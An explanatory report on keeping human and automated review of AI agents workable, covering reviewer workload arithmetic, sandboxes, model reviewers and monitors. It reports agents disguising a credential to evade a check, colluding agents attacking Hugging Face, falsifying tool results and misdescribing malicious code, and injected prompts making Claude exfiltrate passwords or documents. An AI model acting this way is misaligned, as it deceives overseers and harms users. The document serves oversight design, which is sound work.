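A summary that arrives the next morning comes too late to stop an agent. OpenAI faced this problem in 2026 with an internal model that could work on one task for a very long time. Many of its safety controls judged each action separately, and either blocked it or asked the user for approval. When one check detected a login credential and blocked the model, the model disguised the credential to get past the check and continued. OpenAI concluded that each step of a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the outcome.

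OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence so far for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and decides whether the model may continue. This is closer to approval than to an audit, but the user gets a request only when something seems wrong.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine.

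OpenAI published no catch rate, so it is hard to say how good the monitor is. The test also used problems OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. By July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

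A monitor that follows one session can connect an agent's first action with its fiftieth. It would still miss the €95 refunds if each occurred in a separate session, and it would miss the leak to the trading desk unless it had both agents' records.

### How investigators read 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to reconstruct what the agents had done. The three investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

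The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. In each of 12 sweeps, the model went through all the transcripts in sections to look for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

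This made the investigation possible, but the agents' summary reports came to well over a thousand pages. The three expert investigators didn't have time to read much of what several sweeps produced, including the sweeps on large joint projects and on how the agents organised themselves.

To find out whether any transcripts were missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and had an agent search for the action that sent each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely sender for another six. Counting both groups, the 95% interval for the share of all messages whose sender can be found is about 94.6% to almost 100%.

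An earlier version of this check was even more useful, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts and could find the sender for just 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found 6. Either figure meant that most of the relevant activity was probably missing, and OpenAI then provided a much larger set of transcripts.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions for comparison. The estimates were accurate to within seconds where an agent had seen the real time during its work, and to within a few minutes for actions between those points.

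These checks show that the record was nearly complete and the timeline mostly right, but not that the AI agents understood what they read. The investigators found several mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The summarising agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face and described it as a harmless diagnostic test. The summary did not make clear that this description was a deception. When the investigators had another agent check the summary, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, so a second opinion from the same model is a weak check.

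The results of a sweep also depended on what it searched for. An early search for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified the tool results in their own transcripts. After the investigators came across some examples, they added a search for tampering and found at least 96 cases.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They also say that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. They saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

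The falsified tool results affect log counts as well as written summaries, because a count is wrong if the log contains an invented result. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one falsified result. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so those edits did not change what the investigators read.

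## How can the load be kept within what reviewers can handle?

Once the hypothetical payments firm knows that its reviewers are overloaded, it has to change something. Its utilisation is

items an hour × minutes per item ÷ (reviewers × 60),

or 240 × 4 ÷ (12 × 60) = 1.33. To get down to 0.8, it could cut arrivals to 144 items an hour, cut the time for a proper check to 2.4 minutes, or employ 20 reviewers. It could also make each missed item less costly, for example by delaying payments so that someone can still cancel them. Some of the possible remedies have much better evidence behind them than others:

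| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pause agents or limit their requests | Arrivals | A simulation, for institutions such as patent offices |
| Restrict what agents can do | Arrivals and the cost of a miss | AI companies' own measurements |
| Hire reviewers | Capacity | Arithmetic, and records from one software company |
| Have software or another model check first | Arrivals and time per item | Tests by AI companies and outside firms |
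| Make reviewers reason before they approve | Time per item and share of errors caught | Recommended, from research on AI advice |
| Give reviewers breaks and rotate them | Capacity | Recommended, from research on other work |
| Let reviewers stop agents or reverse actions | Arrivals and the cost of a miss | In use, but recommended rather than tested |

### Letting fewer items in

Pausing agents reduces the load immediately. Each of the firm's 40 agents sends about 6 items an hour, so pausing 10 of them cuts arrivals from 240 an hour to 180, and pausing 16 cuts them to 144. A week's pause does little harm if the agent tidies up old supplier records, but much more if it pays overdue invoices.

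The firm could instead keep every agent running and limit how many unanswered requests each may have. With a limit of three, an agent would stop at its third unanswered request until a reviewer answered one. The backlog could then never exceed 120 items, or 40 minutes' work for the team. But a careless click also counts as an answer, so reviewers who hurry would get more requests, and the firm would also have to track how long reviewers spend on each one.

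Limiting the number of items can also make each one bigger. If a developer's agent may open only five pull requests a day, the developer can have it put twice as much into each. Naito expects patent applicants to react the same way. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, therefore caps the time that reviewers spend. A patent office might decide that its examiners will spend at most 100 hours a week on review and carry unfinished work over to the next week. To estimate how much work an application will cause without judging its content, software counts features such as claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the median for past applications to get x, and combines the results into a score:

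score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w come from the office's records of how long reviews took. If every weight is 1, an application with twice the median number of claims and three times the median length scores at least 6. Because no feature can count for less than 1, an applicant can't offset 1,000 pages with a short list of references.

Anyone who exceeds a threshold score or a personal allowance has to give something extra for each submission. Naito wants this to be a verified person's time rather than money, since a wealthy applicant could easily pay a fee that would exclude others. In his illustration, the submitter waits two hours at an office that checks their identity, and longer if the score is higher. He does not recommend this version, which would be especially hard on disabled people and people in remote regions. He uses it only to show that a scheme can meet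 his requirements.

He tested the scheme in a simulation, where it delayed the moment when work exceeded capacity by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. But he had to assume the ranges for all the important quantities. If applicants learn to get around the score within about six years, the scheme keeps work within capacity for longer than hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulated cases. Even in the median case, half of the work exceeds capacity after ten years, and the office has to delay it or turn it away.

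A firm with its own agents has an easier problem, because it can refuse work without making anyone wait at an office. It could still borrow the idea of measuring work by size. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled, and the pull requests also got longer. If review time rose in proportion to length, each reviewer's work grew about 3.6-fold. The real increase was probably smaller, and a company that records review times could calculate it.

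### What the lost speed is worth

Naito argues that an overloaded institution rations review even if it doesn't hold its agents back. It can do so openly, by stated rules, or let it happen through delays and careless checks. This responds to the concern that holding agents back defeats the purpose of deploying them, which is to get work done quickly. The argument is convincing for work that really needs a proper check, since sending reviewers more items doesn't let them check more.

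The objection is stronger if hurried checks are nearly good enough. Suppose the firm limits arrivals to 180 an hour, so that its reviewers can spend 4 minutes on each item instead of 3. It then reviews 480 fewer items a day. On the catch-rate curve used earlier, the number of bad items that get through falls from 2.9 a day to 1.5, so the firm gives up about 330 items for each additional bad one it keeps out.

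If an average item is worth €5 to the firm, the limit pays for itself only when a missed error costs more than about €1,700. A duplicate payment of €18,000 is well above that threshold, but a mistaken €20 refund isn't. The firm should probably slow down the agents that make large payments and let the refund agents run with a lighter check on their work. A single limit for all 40 agents would either slow refunds too much or allow too much risk on large payments.

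### Making review unnecessary

An agent that can't do much damage doesn't need approval for every step. Coding tools limit the damage with a sandbox, a closed environment that the operating system enforces. In Anthropic's version, Claude Code can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with free access to the network could send out any secret it can read, and one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

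Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The remaining prompts matter more on average because they are requests to go outside the sandbox, but the figure doesn't show whether users read them more carefully.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a similar way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from the company's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no permission.

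Sandboxes can fail too, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several cases. In one, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, needed to connect to Anthropic's servers to function. Someone showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because the servers were on its approved list. Anthropic now blocks requests that use a login key other than the user's.

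In another case, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but asked it to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the user had asked for the action would not have caught the problem, because the user had asked for it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have worked. Nannini and colleagues make a similar argument about EU law, that cybersecurity standards for systems that use tools must address access rights in the system's architecture.

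These limits take effort to maintain because someone has to configure each new thing the agent should be able to do. They can also make monitoring harder. Cowork's isolation kept companies' security software from tracking the agent's activity, and the logs administrators can retrieve afterwards do not replace live monitoring.

Reversible actions need less review beforehand. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in the user's project without a check, because developers can inspect and undo the edits later. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. The payments firm could hold each transfer until the evening to give reviewers time to cancel it, but they would still need to check the riskiest payments before then.

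Firms can also write rules for routine cases. Auto mode always allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and sends riskier actions to a model for review. Users' own rules can be much too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found a user whose settings always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

The €95 refunds would pass most rules about single payments. A monthly budget for all refunds would work better because it would run out early and the agents would have to stop and ask, even if nobody had suspected a problem just below €100.

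### How many reviewers would be enough?

Unless the firm reduces the number of items or speeds up the checks, it needs more than its current 12 reviewers. Its agents create 240 × 4 = 960 minutes of review work an hour. That would occupy 16 reviewers working without pause, or 16/0.8 = 20 reviewers at a utilisation of 0.8.

Under the simple queueing model with one shared queue, 17 reviewers would keep the average wait before a check to about 3 minutes, and 20 would cut it to about 15 seconds. Few firms would hire three more people for that reduction alone. The better reason to have 20 is that reviewers take breaks, fall ill and get long contracts to review, and that work arrives in bursts. With 20 reviewers, a fifth of their time is spare, but it also has to cover training and audits of items that software approved.

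The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the time per item. If the agents' requests get longer and a proper check takes 6 minutes, the firm needs 24 reviewers working without pauses, or 30 at a utilisation of 0.8. New reviewers also have to know the work, because someone who can't recognise a wrong payment adds little review capacity.

Growth soon uses up the extra capacity. If the work grows at a rate g per year and the number of reviewers stays the same, it exceeds capacity after

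years = ln(capacity ÷ current work) ÷ ln(1 + g).

If volume grows 30% a year, a team of 20 reviewers reaches capacity after about ten months. Naito calculates that doubling capacity postpones the problem by only 2.6 years at this rate. Slowing the growth is more effective, since halving the rate to 15% nearly doubles the time before the team is full. He assumes that volume grows steadily, but a firm can prevent this by deploying fewer agents. If it doubles its agents every year, however, each doubling of the review team will last one year.

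### Proofs that a computer can check

People can skip much of the checking if a computer can verify the work. Mathematics is the clearest example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts came with many proofs in Lean, which Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

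A referee may take weeks to follow a long proof and still miss a mistake. If the proof is written in Lean, the software checks every step, and the referee mainly has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. That statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Most of the manuscripts' main results still lack this protection, as only about 42% had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 more. A formal proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or important.

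Few other jobs have such an exact standard. Ordinary software can check that an invoice's amount matches the purchase order and that the account number is the one on file, but not whether the firm needed the goods or the supplier delivered them. Each property that software can reliably check saves the reviewer time, which is one way to shorten a proper check from 4 minutes without rushing it. Tests do the same for code, but someone still has to check that they test the right thing.

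### When one model checks another

Where no exact test exists, a firm can have a second AI model review the agent's work, which can greatly reduce the load on people. In the example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of the 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user without the reviewing model. The model approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

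AI companies have published miss and false-alarm rates for these reviewers:

| Reviewer | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick first filter | 6.6% of 52 real cases | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic, filter plus slower second look | 17% of the same cases | 0.4% of the same actions |
| Anthropic, improved version, artificial attacks | 7% | Not reported for this test |
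| OpenAI, artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% may overstate the false alarms, since users approve nearly everything and some of the blocked requests may have been dangerous. All these figures come from the companies that sell the tools. The 7%, down from 12% before improvements, comes from attacks that Apollo Research designed to find weaknesses, so the rate in real traffic may differ. The first two rows and the last come from models that both companies have since surpassed, and Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models did better in their tests.

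The first two rows also show what a firm gives up for fewer interruptions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. On average, the quick filter alone would catch 9.3 of the 10 and raise about 850 false alarms. Adding the second look would reduce the catches to 8.3 and the false alarms to about 40. A person checking every alarm from the quick filter would therefore see about 800 more harmless actions to catch one more dangerous one, and would probably miss some dangerous ones because they are so rare.

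Reviewing finished code seems harder for AI than blocking dangerous commands. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that four AI reviewers together passed only 41.5% of a benchmark's tests, and Codex alone passed 20.1%. About 84% of the AI reviewers' comments were useful, so the scores were low partly because the reviewers looked for different problems from those in the tests. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole codebase and run the code instead of seeing only the change.

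A second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The payments firm's agents produce 9.6 bad items a day. If a reviewing model catches 90% of them, about one a day gets past it. But suppose 30% of the bad items come from documents that both models misread in the same way. If the reviewer catches none of these and 90% of the rest, 3.6 get past it. Adding another copy of the reviewer would still let 2.9 through. In Litvak's test, too, some errors got past every AI reviewer.

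Anthropic tries to reduce this overlap by showing the reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve something, and Anthropic found that including the omitted text made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, however, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

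People and models can miss the same dangers too, so a human check after the model can catch less than their separate catch rates suggest. In Anthropic's experiment with testers, auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have stopped about 16 of those if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, but they stopped 6, probably because some commands were harder to recognise as dangerous.

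Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it doesn't cover what an agent does inside the sandbox. Naito adds that a person who is legally accountable for the result must still check whether the model is reliable, even when the model has approved the work. The firm can check this by auditing what the model approved, which takes far less time than reviewing everything.

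### Making reviewers think first

For decisions that people still have to make, Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic friction", meaning steps that make a reviewer think before approving. A reviewer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose when to see it. At high-stakes moments, the screen might prompt the reviewer to state the assumption their approval depends on, or show several options instead of one to accept or reject.

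Recording a decision first should reduce anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on research into how people use AI advice, but did not test them on people who review agents' work. The early evidence they cite suggests that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so many reviewers may turn the extra step off if their firm lets them. Users accept explanations more readily, but explanations are less promising. Naito notes that they have often failed to reduce automation bias, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an explanation can itself become an anchor.

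Friction adds to review time, and the amount depends on how many items get the extra step. If each of the 240 hourly items took one minute longer, the firm would need 25 reviewers instead of 20 at a utilisation of 0.8. If only the riskiest tenth took the extra minute, it would need 20.5.

Friction could make review worse in an overloaded team. The firm's 12 reviewers have only 3 minutes per item. If they spend one of those minutes writing down a decision, they have 2 minutes left to look for faults, and on the earlier curve they would miss 4.3 bad items a day instead of 2.9. To compensate, writing down the decision would have to make them much better at finding faults in those 2 minutes. It therefore makes sense to reduce the load first, then add friction where a mistake would be serious.

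Batch review may save time. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, then presents all of it together. A reviewer who sees 20 refunds from one agent side by side might also notice that most are just under €100.

### Breaks, rotation and the power to stop

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend fixed breaks, shorter shifts for high-stakes work and moving people between tasks. Fixed breaks don't depend on people noticing that they are tired. They reduce capacity in the short run, since 10 minutes off in every hour would cut the firm's team from 180 items an hour to 150. Breaks helped Mackworth's observers, but their task was much more like monitoring a running agent than checking an invoice.

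Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than early in a session. If fatigue caused the difference, decisions made might be a better guide than hours worked to when someone needs a break. A developer can get through 50 prompts in an afternoon of coding, while the firm's reviewers would take over three hours to reach 50 items at their normal pace. This one experiment isn't enough to set a limit, but a firm could plant errors at different points in a shift to see when its own reviewers start to miss more.

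Rotation can also preserve skill if people sometimes do the work without AI. A clerk who used to match 60 invoices a day by hand took about 8 minutes for each. Doing five a day by hand would take 40 minutes, or about 8% of the working day. An overloaded team would notice the lost time, and the benefit is slow to appear and hard to measure.

Incentives are easier to change. Mitchell and colleagues advise against output targets that discourage scrutiny, and against having people approve work they benefit from. The software company did the opposite when it asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, because the same engineers reviewed one another's changes.

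Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, because an agent whose request is refused can still send the next one. Pausing it keeps the 6 items it sends each hour out of the queue until someone has found the cause. Some stops can be automatic. If Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if there is no user to ask.

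Finally, a firm can leave some decisions entirely to people. Auto mode should never approve sending private code or passwords outside the user's organisation. Users who want to send them have to turn auto mode off or run the command themselves, which takes more thought than clicking "approve". The payments firm could treat changes to suppliers' bank details in the same way. The agent would prepare the form, and an employee would phone the supplier on a known number and enter the new account by hand. Ten changes a day at 10 minutes each would take less than 2 of the team's 96 daily working hours.
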